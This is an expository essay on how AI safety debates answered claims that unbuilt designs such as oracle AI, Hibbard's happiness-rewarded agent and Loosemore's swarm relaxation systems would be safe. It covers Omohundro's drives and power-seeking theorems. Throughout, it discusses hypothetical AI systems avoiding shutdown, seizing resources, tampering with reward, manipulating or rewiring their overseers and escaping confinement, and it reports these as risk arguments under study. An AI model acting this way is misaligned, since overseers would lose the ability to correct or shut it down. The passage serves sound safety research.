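# How AI safety debates have answered claims that an unbuilt AI design would be safe

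## The risk arguments, and what a safe design would have to show

Many researchers and philosophers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. These risk arguments usually concern a particular kind of system, most often agents, which select actions for their expected effects on the world. Since about 2001, critics have replied that a different kind of system would avoid the danger. Usually nobody had built the system when its advocate first described it, or the advocate kept the details private. Such a system is a counterexample design, a proposed system offered as a case in which a risk argument fails. Whether it succeeds as a counterexample depends on its architecture, meaning its parts, how they connect, and how the system learns and chooses its outputs.

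Some proposals take away the machine's power to act. An oracle AI would only answer questions. A tool AI, a phrase used by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, would compute and display options, and a person would decide what to do with them. Other proposals keep the agent but change where its goals come from, for instance by building them in as fixed quantities for the agent to minimize or by copying the way the human brain learns. Reinforcement learning, which is training that changes a system so that it obtains more of a reward signal, is also central to many of the disputes. It is a standard way of producing agents, and giving it up may make a system less capable as well as less dangerous.

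### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Most of these critics had in mind an argument from *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The paper identifies several "drives" that would appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", and defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, keep themselves running and gather resources. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) illustrates self-protection with a chess machine. A machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess once somebody turns it off. The argument doesn't assume that the machine feels fear or has a survival instinct.

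That conclusion requires the machine to weigh outcomes in a fairly consistent way, and Omohundro argued that it would come to do so. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burn fuel and end up no better off by its own standards, and a rival can make money out of it. He reasoned that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such flaws. The limit of this process is an agent that maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted value of the outcomes of its actions. This step is weaker than it looks, because an agent that does not expect to meet such a rival loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs, as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who shares the general worry, observed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

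The phrase "any design" is also limited to systems that seek goals. In his March 2008 conference presentation, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applied whether engineers built the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Richard Loosemore later attacked this picture of how an advanced machine works. In the talk, Omohundro used "almost every" in place of the paper's "any", and he listed three odd cases in which a system would change its goals. In one, the system adds a desire for retribution to deter an enemy.

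Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems will have certain drives unless these are explicitly counteracted. Describing a goal-seeking machine with a working safeguard therefore doesn't contradict him, since he asked for careful design. But he doubted that simple safeguards would work. He thought a system that gains by rewriting its own code will treat a barrier around the code as a problem to solve. If it were given an aversion to modifying itself, it might build a second system to do the work.

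Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argued that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he discussed were survival, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He allowed some exceptions, since a program that can copy itself need not care about any single copy, and an agent with a reliable expert to consult may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He conceded less about resources. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking the count, provided that it had nothing better to do with its effort. A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final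 goal, so high intelligence would not guarantee that a machine was kind.

### What one safe design can refute

Bostrom introduces his thesis with the words "almost any intelligent agent" but writes "many" in the formal statement. The difference matters because much of the later dispute depends on which of the two claims a risk argument needs.

One possible safe design, even if it is never built, refutes the claim that every advanced AI would be dangerous. Even a thousand such designs would not refute the claim that most designs would be dangerous, which can't be assessed without first specifying how to count designs. A third kind of claim is about the designs that people are likely to build, so it depends on what is feasible and what buyers want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the risk argument, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) treats as a leading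 formulation, is of this third kind. Carlsmith argues that there will be strong incentives to build powerful agents, and that agents with acceptable goals will be much harder to build than agents with bad goals that still look attractive to deploy. An unbuilt design does not weaken this argument unless there is some reason to think that people would build it and use it in place of the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue for AI risk, gave a reason in 2008 to distrust claims about every possible mind. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion ways to specify a mind in a trillion bits or fewer, so a statement of the form "all minds do X" has about that many chances to be false, while "at least one mind does X" has as many chances to be true. He advised against saying that all minds do something, or that none do. His reasoning counts equally against the claim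 that any sufficiently intelligent machine will see that cruelty is wrong and the claim that any such machine will seize whatever it can. Someone who argues for AI risk and accepts this reasoning has already granted that a safe advanced mind is possible.

The argument does not apply to generalisations that follow from the definition of the class, which hold however many minds the class contains. For example, no mind in Yudkowsky's set needs two trillion bits, because the set is defined to exclude such minds. Omohundro meant his drives to follow in roughly this way from what it is to seek a goal. The size of the space also does not show what fraction of minds is dangerous, or which minds a company will train.

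### Switching off or staying on

A claim about most goals can at least be made precise, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent can either switch off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. It picks the outcome with the highest reward. An observer who knows nothing about its goals treats the four rewards as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4, without any assumption that the agent values survival. If staying on gives access to n outcomes, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 9/10 for nine outcomes and 99/100 for ninety-nine.

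The same result holds without a random draw. Four fixed rewards, 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 goes to switching off in 6 of these, and to an outcome that requires staying on in the other 18, which is again three quarters.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published in conference proceedings in 2021) proved a general theorem by counting permutations in this way. Its setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, form all the reassignments of its rewards to states, and count how many of them lead an optimal policy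 to a given set of long-run destinations. Suppose one such set contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. If the two sets share no states with the remaining destinations, at least as many reassignments lead an optimal policy to the larger set as to the smaller one.

Shutdown is modelled as a state that the agent can never leave. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only the long-run pattern it settles into matters, and shutdown is just one of the possible patterns. Most reward functions, in the voting sense, therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the rules of the game stay the same but arbitrary rewards replace the score. Optimal play still tends to keep Pac-Man alive, because death leads to a single "game over" state while survival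 leaves thousands of long-run patterns open.

They also define a state's power as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions, with a correction for the reward of the state itself. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2, which is the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, which is the expected value of the higher of two draws.

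The theorem proves only part of the worry. "Most" here means that at least as many permutations favour the larger set as oppose it, so the theorem alone does not establish the 3/4 found in the small example. Turner and colleagues asked whether a million ways of matching up the sets would imply a stronger incentive than a single one, but left the question open. They conjectured that optimal policies would gather resources at the expense of others, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power from anybody else. The proofs also concern optimal policies, which trained systems seldom reach in complicated environments.

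Later work has loosened that last condition. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two further extensions. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli covered a broad class of decision rules that can be retargeted across a family of goals. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The retargeting theorem, like the original one, describes a tendency across goals and proves nothing about any particular agent.

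### Three ways out of the example

The arithmetic holds only if the agent ranks outcomes, its goals are effectively random, and it has a full set of options. A designer can try to build a system for which at least one of these conditions is false.

The counting argument does not apply to a system that does not choose by outcome. A program that prints the most probable answer to a question never compares a world in which it is running with a world in which it is off, so the figure of 3/4 tells us nothing about it. Most oracle and tool proposals try to avoid the argument in this way. But a capable system might not work like that inside, since a machine trained to give answers that people rate highly could come to pick answers for their effect on people. Turner and Tadepalli's extension also leaves fewer systems exempt, because a similar result can hold for systems that are not perfect optimisers.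 However, Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, in which case reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that ranks outcomes by their reward.

The philosopher Thorstad's central objection to the theorem is that carefully chosen goals are not random draws. He imagines a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added as options, the great majority of ways to permute these values among the acts favour a crime, yet the person is no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage the bad kinds of power-seeking. The point that designers choose the objective also came up in a 2019 public debate among prominent AI researchers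 over instrumental convergence.

Suppose that when a machine ought to switch off, training makes that its best outcome nine times in ten, and the tenth time its best outcome is drawn at random from all those available. If staying on can lead to three outcomes, staying on is optimal with probability 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5 per cent. With 99 outcomes instead of three, this rises only to 9.9 per cent. The risk depends almost entirely on how often training fails and in what way, and the theorem covers neither. Even so, 7.5 per cent would be a poor failure rate for a machine that could do great harm.

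The remaining way out of the argument is to change the agent's options. If staying on leads to one outcome instead of three, the probability that it is optimal falls to 1/2, and if staying on is impossible, the probability falls to zero. Confining an oracle to a sealed computer is an attempt to remove options, but the confinement has to hold against a system that may look for ways around it. A designer can also add harmless alternatives to staying on. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland offers seven outcomes and staying out of it offers three, staying out is optimal only 3 times in 10.

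He offers Dreamland as a dilemma, not an engineering plan. If most agents would walk into it, then the danger is easy to fix. If a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike, and value them alike, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour. The second answer is surely more believable, and it does weaken the theorem. If the three outcomes of staying on always had equal reward, they would count as one, and the 3/4 would drop to 1/2. But unlike the sheep-counting states, the futures open to a machine that keeps running differ in ways that would matter for a great many goals, so Dreamland is a stronger objection to the counting method than to the claim that the chess machine has a reason to stay on.

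### Four questions, and who has to answer them

An advocate who claims that a design avoids the risk arguments in one of these ways also has to answer four questions that recur in the disputes.

A safe design would have to meet four requirements. It must be specified in enough detail that a critic can trace how it would produce an output, including a harmful one. It must avoid the danger even when the system is capable enough to do the work people want and to find plans its makers did not foresee. It must be competitive enough that people who could have a more dangerous system would choose this one. And it must stay as designed after users, rivals and the system's own further learning have had time to change it.

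An advocate can refute a claim about every design by answering the first two questions well, but needs good answers to all four to refute a claim about what people are likely to build.

People disagree about whether the advocate of a design owes any answers. Those who fear the worst tend to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the machine, because a mistake might be irreversible. Yudkowsky held that the task is to create one particular system whose good effects someone can legitimately assert, and that this requires no forecast about arbitrary AI systems. Defenders of the risk arguments also say they have found a flaw in each of the many easy remedies that critics have proposed, often from the audience at conferences. This is some evidence that the next easy remedy will fail too, but it is weaker because the people judging the flaws were often those whose argument was under attack.

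Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk. He argues that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals, and that seeking some power falls far short of seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He says the catastrophic version of instrumental convergence is a strong claim that needs "a correspondingly strong argument". He cites work by Dmitri Gallow arguing that nobody can derive a troubling kind of power-seeking without substantive assumptions about what the agents are like.

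The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. If a risk argument is meant to apply to any advanced AI, with few assumptions about how it works, a coherent sketch of a safe design is a fair counterexample. A critic who goes on to tell a government or a laboratory that precautions are unnecessary, because the systems that get built will resemble the sketch, is making a prediction about engineering and markets that the sketch alone does not support.

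## Designs said to understand what their makers meant, 2001 to 2015

An agent that wants people to be happy, and is intelligent enough to know what makes them happy, seems to need no further safeguard. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an early design of this kind, although he took the danger of AI seriously. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), he expected intelligent machines within about a century and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards, and he wanted regulations requiring them to "unconditionally love all humans".

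He rejected rules of conduct such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, arguing that every rule is ambiguous and that a superintelligence would look for loopholes. He preferred to shape the goals the machine learned. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the finished recogniser permanently into a much more capable machine as the source of its reward. That machine would learn by reinforcement to do whatever made people happy, and it could also learn to predict their future happiness and use those predictions to choose its actions.

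Hibbard anticipated some of the problems, including that a machine maximising average happiness might let unhappy people die. He therefore took as his model a mother who values each of her children. He also said that the machine must have no self-interested values. But this rule achieves less than he hoped, because even without such values, a machine that gets its reward from human happiness has the same reason to stay switched on as Omohundro's chess machine.

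### The smile classifier

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), used Hibbard's column as an example of failure in a book chapter that he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. He argued that a neural network that had learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If a superintelligence took its reward from that network, it could get far more reward by filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces than by pleasing people. Nobody would notice the fault during development, because the machine could not yet make such things.

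Hibbard objected on several mailing lists. In his first email, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), he complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, it would recognise human expressions better than any person could, and a molecular smiley would not fool it. He also said that he had replaced the idea in 2004. In the newer version, one learning process keeps updating its recognition of humans and their happiness, and is rewarded by people's agreement. Another process learns how to act, and is rewarded by the happiness that the first one recognises.

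Hibbard was blunter in public. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. Versions of this objection recur throughout the later debate.

In his email of 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the objection confuses telling two images apart with classifying them as the programmers wanted. A machine can easily tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, because the two images are different strings of ones and zeros. That ability doesn't determine whether it will put them in different classes, because the images carry no labels showing which class the programmers wanted. In his example, the training set has three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "minus". The machine is later given eighteen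 new items, including two human smiles and three molecular smileys. One rule accepts only the two human smiles and another accepts all five, but both rules fit the training set perfectly.

Logic alone allows even more possibilities, because the fifteen old labels rule out none of the 2^18 (262,144) ways to sort eighteen new items into two classes. The learning method, more examples, or something already built into the learner can narrow the choice, but a bigger computer can't. Yudkowsky compared this to an often-told story about a network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks, but which had learned to detect cloudy days instead. He thought a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if given the same photographs.

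Hibbard had a good answer to part of this. People also generalise from a few examples, and they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human being. In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard said he had deliberately left his learning algorithm unspecified because nobody yet knew the right one. He believed that brains work by reinforcement learning, using very complex algorithms that are still unknown, and so show that reinforcement learning is adequate for intelligence. A superintelligence of the same general type could learn the human consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as humans do. This was the first time in these disputes that anyone had used the human brain as a working example of an unbuilt design.

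The example shows that a physical system can learn to tell faces from smileys as people do, but the system an engineer builds may not learn this, since a brain starts with equipment that the engineer may not know how to copy. Yudkowsky (2006) had already complained about this way of arguing in his email of 6 June. He wrote that an advocate can always appeal to some "different algorithm" that lacks the problem, and that by the same reasoning the advocate could say that all a safe AI needs is a computer program and leave the choice of program as an implementation detail.

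The proviso about agreement is a bigger problem than the classification of faces. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine with Hibbard's 2004 design might fill space with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny smiles. Hibbard could reply that speakers are plainly not people agreeing. But a machine with enough power could also change people so that they genuinely agreed, which would make their agreement worthless.

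In a 2011 conference paper, Yudkowsky added that even if the classifier excluded every molecular smiley, the machine's best outcome would be as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed, which is not what anyone meant by happiness. He thought competent programmers found his scenario absurd because they were imagining a "ghost-in-the-machine", an agent that exists before its code, reads the code over, and fixes the programmer's mistakes. He had made the same point to Hibbard in 2006: "The AI *is* the code." If a machine does interpret its instructions charitably, it does so because some part of its program makes it.

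### What Hibbard changed

In September 2012 Hibbard published a short retraction, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). He wrote that the true error in his 2001 idea was that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general problem to a 2005 book by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, and did not credit Yudkowsky. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but added that his own admission had made it moot.

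Hibbard's new work changed the source of the machine's motivation. An agent that maximises a reward signal has a reason to tamper with whatever produces the signal, a failure researchers call wireheading. A model-based utility function instead computes value from the agent's model of the world, which the agent may have learned for itself. The agent uses this model to predict the effects of an act before acting, so a plan to hold a false picture in front of its own camera scores badly. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writings, Hibbard says that his May 2012 paper on such functions "solves the 'wireheading' problem".

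This does not by itself fix the error he had admitted. If a machine alters people so that they are easily satisfied, the change is real. A function that counts satisfied people would therefore include them, unless its designer also required the machine to judge the future by something other than the preferences it creates. For the wider problem, Hibbard relied on another 2012 paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which he described as defining an agent and arguing that it avoids known types of risk to humans.

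The 2012 papers changed the proposal considerably, but they were not a concession to Yudkowsky. Hibbard had dropped hard-wired recognition two years before their exchange, and he attributed the later change to other people's work on reward. Still, the error he accepted closely resembled the chirping speakers, since in both cases the machine manufactures approval instead of earning it.

The institute also came to view Hibbard more favorably. It gave his paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* a prize for the best safety paper at a 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with the broad abilities of a human mind), and he became a MIRI research associate that December. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) cited his work in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* when explaining what sort of utility function they meant. Luke Muehlhauser was then the institute's executive director.

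### Goertzel's request for an argument

Ben Goertzel led the open-source AGI project OpenCog. He was also an adviser to the Singularity Institute and had formerly held the title of its director of research. Some of the institute's supporters had told him that continuing his project was equivalent to killing everyone. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) asked for the reasoning behind the idea that anyone who built advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably cause human extinction. He accepted that AGI could kill everyone but had found no clear logical argument that it probably would.

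He therefore assembled one himself from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may soon drift into disregarding people.
3. Once a machine reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself very rapidly and humans can do little to stop it.
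4. A hard takeoff that does not begin from a provably friendly design will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion roughly follows from the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible, though engineers do not pick minds at random. He doubted the others more. He thought human values were probably robust, because they had already changed many times and taken many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but not before a machine had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human.

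Goertzel's request for an argument was fair, because the people he was answering had claimed that disaster was likely, and showing that it is possible does not support that claim. Some defenders thought the case was already simple. They argued that a machine that quickly becomes very powerful will fix its goals in place, and that almost any goals that leave out part of what people value will have terrible results at that scale. This restates Goertzel's reconstruction and depends on the same premises.

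He also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. He argued that applying a proof about a mathematical computer to a real one requires assumptions about physics, which scientists may revise, and that nobody knows how to define "friendliness" precisely enough to prove that a system has it. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might be a path to provable safety, but that it needed too much computing power to be practical or to compete with other designs.

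Goertzel recommended that engineers build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. The plan is sensible if early systems give useful warning of how later ones will behave. Yudkowsky meant his classifier as a case where they don't, because it works well until the machine is powerful enough to exploit its flaw. Goertzel gave no experiment that would detect such a flaw in advance, but he was surely right that people would learn things from working systems that they could not learn from thought alone. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) later discussed their differences publicly in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, starting from a list of points they agreed on.

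### Loosemore's two kinds of machine

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, made the fullest attempt to turn Hibbard's complaint into an argument about architecture. He had written a 2012 chapter with Goertzel on why an intelligence explosion is probable, so he did not base his argument on slow progress. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore 2014), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, takes its title from a scenario in which a machine that must maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore grouped this scenario with the molecular smileys and Omohundro's resource-hungry machine, and argued that all three look plausible only to people who assume one particular kind of AI.

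He called that kind "Canonical Logical AI". Its knowledge consists of atoms, each with a clear meaning, which logical machinery combines into propositions about the world. Every proposition has a degree of truth, and fixed rules derive new propositions from old ones. The atoms contain no active machinery that could make their combinations unpredictable. The design also has a motivation system that holds explicit goal statements, breaks them into subgoals, and picks actions to maximise expected utility.

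His alternative was "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence". Its atoms may have no clear meaning on their own, and each may contain active machinery. They adjust their states in parallel to satisfy a large number of weak constraints between them. The system can violate a weak constraint, incurring a penalty, when enough others conflict with it. Loosemore expected the motivation system to work by the same mechanism, so that much context would influence every decision and no single line of code would contain the goal.

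A toy calculation shows the appeal. One unit stands for the plan "put everyone on a drip" and switches on only if its support from other units totals more than zero. "People will report pleasure" contributes +3. "People object", "doctors call this harm" and "the programmers said no" contribute −2 each. The total is −3, so the plan stays off. Without any one of the objections, the total is still −1. Leaving out one consideration, the usual cause of failure in the doomsday stories, therefore doesn't make a system like this fail.

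But if "people will report pleasure" contributes +7, the total with all three objections present is +1, and the plan switches on. The mechanism balances considerations at whatever strengths they have, and nothing in it makes those strengths humane. Such a system can also maximise something without having a written utility function. In a simple network where the influence between any two units is equal in both directions, and units update one at a time, each change raises or preserves a single overall score. That score ranks states of the network rather than futures of the world, so it doesn't make the network the dangerous kind of agent. The result may also not apply to Loosemore's atoms, which may be too complicated, but he didn't say enough about them for anyone to tell.

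### Asking before acting

Loosemore also proposed "checking code", a part of the program that compares what the machine plans to do with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called something similar an extremely good idea in his 2011 paper, but warned that if the code tells the machine to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any change to the code could. Loosemore found this bizarre, because a machine that has to ask before it acts would ask the programmers about the rewiring before doing it.

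Loosemore posted the longer version of his essay, titled *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many of MIRI's supporters wrote. In it, he called the move a bait-and-switch. He said that Yudkowsky had quietly assumed that efficiency outranks every other directive, and that a designer could easily place it lower.

Yudkowsky and Loosemore had different programs in mind. Yudkowsky's program maximises a quantity, and a machine that maximises reported satisfaction does have a reason to tamper with the people who report it. Loosemore's program puts every plan through a check before acting on it. He was right that a working check would stop the machine from rewiring its programmers, because rewiring them is itself a plan.

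The remaining question is whether anyone can build the gate. It has to recognise which acts need approval, describe them so that people understand what they are approving, and distinguish freely given approval from approval that has been engineered. Readers of the LessWrong essay raised this problem in 2015. One suggested that a sufficiently clever machine would not need force, because it could lead people step by step to want the drip, much as food makers lead people to want tastier food. Loosemore replied that people who heard of such a scheme beforehand would refuse, so the checking code would block it. The reader answered that some of the machine's plans would be too complicated for anyone to understand when asked. Loosemore had described the checking code in only a few sentences, too few to settle the question.

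### The doctrine of infallibility

Loosemore's central charge in the symposium paper was that the doomsday scenarios contradict themselves. He said that they depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine built on this doctrine can be uncertain about many things, but when it meets evidence that one of its conclusions is unsound, it cannot consider that its own reasoning may have gone wrong.

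Loosemore argued that any superintelligence would know that its reasoning is fallible. It would know that some of its concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut searches short for lack of time, sometimes with a different result depending on where it stops. Yet in the scenario, when programmers tell the machine that the drip plan must result from a design error, it must reply that it doesn't care. Loosemore thought that no coherent intelligence could know it was fallible and also accept the doctrine that its conclusions were infallible. He predicted that the machine would notice the conflict and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation system, so that even the worst-designed logical AI would never become a menace.

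The argument holds for one kind of machine, whose goal is "human happiness" and whose own understanding of those words determines what they mean. Human protests would then be evidence about what happiness is, and a machine that ignored them would be making a factual mistake of the kind a superintelligence should rarely make.

The argument does not work against a machine whose goal is whatever its code scores. That machine can accept that the programmers meant something else, made an error and are horrified, and still go on with the plan, because none of these facts changes the score. It is not holding on to any belief it treats as infallible. A reader of the LessWrong essay made a similar point in an exchange that survives with Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies*, saying that the AI is superintelligent, "but its authors are not". If they define benevolence badly and tell the machine to maximise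 it, the machine may correctly believe that forcing people counts as benevolent under their definition.

The prediction that a bad machine will repair itself has the same weakness. According to Omohundro's argument for goal protection, a machine judges a proposed change to itself by its current goals. It would make itself kinder only if something in those goals favoured the change. Loosemore needed to explain why they would, and the machine's knowledge that it sometimes makes errors does not explain this.

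### Zero and seven billion

Loosemore defended his preferred architecture, swarm relaxation, by arguing that there were "precisely zero" logical AIs functioning at or near the human level but "approximately seven billion" swarm relaxation intelligences, meaning humans. He cited 1986 work by the cognitive scientist James McClelland and colleagues for the view that weak constraints best describe human thinking.

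Nobody had built a logical AI, which is a reasonable objection to anyone who claimed to know how such AIs would inevitably behave. But the comparison is between machines that nobody has built and people who already exist. In the LessWrong version, Loosemore conceded that nobody had built a swarm relaxation AGI either, and that there was "little or no research" into using the method for a whole architecture.

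If McClelland's description is right, human brains show that general intelligence can run on many soft constraints and doesn't require a single explicit goal. They also show that an intelligent being can take a sentence such as "make everyone happy" in roughly the sense the speaker intended. The claim that every advanced mind must be a literal-minded maximiser is therefore false, or at least has a very large number of apparent exceptions.

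Seven billion humans do not show that such a mind would be safe with different drives or much greater power. Some people rob and torture even though they understand perfectly well what their victims want. The drives that restrain most people come from human evolution and upbringing, so an engineer who copied only the constraint mechanism would not automatically get them. Humans also belong to one species, with much the same brains and drives, and live among others who can usually resist them, so they amount to far fewer than seven billion separate tests.

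Hibbard had used the brain as a working example eight years earlier, but never as an example of safety. In 2001 he had warned that giving humans superintelligence would be dangerous because they are selfish and do not love everyone. He noted that the highest human IQ on record was about 200, only twice the average, while the largest computers had perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average computer. Humans have had little chance to show how they would use an advantage that large over everyone else, and the history of people with smaller advantages is not reassuring.

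### Knowing and caring

Loosemore had argued that a machine too confused to tell pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be too confused to learn that a million amps would fry its circuits, and so would never become dangerous. The best-known reply came in 2013, before the symposium paper, when Rob Bensinger argued on LessWrong that an intelligent machine can know exactly what its makers meant but will act on that knowledge only if its goals already require it to.

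Bensinger's other main point was that programmers have to write the goals of the first, fairly simple version of the machine, which he called the seed, before there is a superintelligence that could tell them how. By the time the machine understands them better than they understand themselves, it is already acting on goals they gave it when neither they nor it understood the matter well. He allowed that programmers might build a machine to follow the real meaning of their instructions. But they would have to make it care about that meaning from the start, and if they could do that reliably, they would already have solved the problem.

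This argument refutes the claim that intelligence alone would make a machine do what people meant. It is weaker against Loosemore's design, because it depends on the machine storing its goals separately from its knowledge. In a swarm relaxation system the same mechanism handles both, and one participant in the 2015 discussion suggested that the AIs people were likely to build might be unable to keep the two separate. If so, a gross error about what "happiness" means in the goals should also show up as a gross error elsewhere, and the builders would notice it early, which would be a real advantage. But humans presumably also use the same mechanisms for both, and a person can still understand another's wishes in detail without adopting them.

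Another reader of the LessWrong version thought that Loosemore's case came close to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which a speaker protects a generalisation by redefining its terms to exclude counterexamples. If an AI caused a catastrophe, Loosemore could say that it hadn't been a true superintelligence. He answered with a story about a swimmer who loses a leg, supposedly to a sea slug. Someone can deny that a sea slug did it without committing the fallacy, because there are independent reasons to think that a small animal with a soft mouth can't bite through bone. Loosemore said he likewise had independent reasons to think that a mind with a gross contradiction at its core could not be superintelligent.

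This correctly answers the charge of fallacy, but the argument then depends entirely on the independent reasons. These come down to the supposed contradiction, which a machine with badly chosen goals need not contain. The reader had also asked what one would expect to observe if Loosemore were wrong. His answer named no observation, and it would have been hard to name one because he had not said how a swarm relaxation machine would acquire its constraints, what would set their strengths, or how they would hold up as the machine learned. Language models would later give both sides something to examine when debating whether machines grasp human intentions.

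The reader called the sea-slug answer reassuring but still wondered whether Loosemore had stretched the definition of intelligence. Few others in the exchange changed their views much. In his symposium abstract, Loosemore had predicted that an unstable machine would modify itself "to make itself safe". In the LessWrong abstract he wrote "less unstable, and (probably) safer", a more cautious forecast from the same argument. Yudkowsky (2015) was still using the molecular smiley faces example in *The Value Loading Problem*.

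## Oracle AI: systems that only answer questions, 2002 to 2019

An oracle AI would only answer questions, whereas Loosemore's checking code would let a machine act once people had approved its plan. Bostrom suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. The design is attractive because people could ask a superintelligent machine how to cure a disease and still decide for themselves what to do with the answer.

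People have used "oracle AI" to mean two different designs. In one, the machine may have any goals, even very bad ones, and its builders rely on a sealed computer with a single channel for questions and answers. This design fails if the seal fails or if the machine achieves its goals through its answers. In the other, the builders give the machine the goal of answering well, so that it has nothing to gain by getting out. This design fails if they specify "answering well" badly, the same problem Hibbard had with specifying happiness. In 2012, participants in a LessWrong discussion were still arguing about which design was standard, and Karnofsky presented his tool AI as distinct from both.

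In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that a question-answering machine with no goals of its own might pose fewer risks and make a useful first step, but he expected people to build autonomous machines eventually anyway. He also considered confining a machine, and pointed out that a perfectly sealed one would be useless, because people have to observe a machine to get any use from it, and observing it lets information out. Information would have to be kept from getting in as well, he argued, because a superintelligence that had read human writing could work out how to persuade its keepers. Chalmers concluded that nobody could confine a superintelligence that wanted to escape, though confinement might hold for earlier and weaker systems while people studied them.

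In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined methods of controlling an oracle. They discussed physical security, the risk that the oracle would manipulate the people questioning it, and which questions would be safe to ask. They similarly concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. That comparison could help someone choose between two projects, but a design that is still potentially dangerous is not a counterexample to the arguments for AI risk.

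Some critics went further and argued that an oracle must be an agent. In the informal version recorded in Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI*, an oracle could believe many things, few of which are correct, so some process must select the correct ones, and that process has a goal. This doesn't show that an oracle must be an agent, because a program that fits a straight line to data also selects one line out of infinitely many without being an agent.

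### The AI-box role-plays

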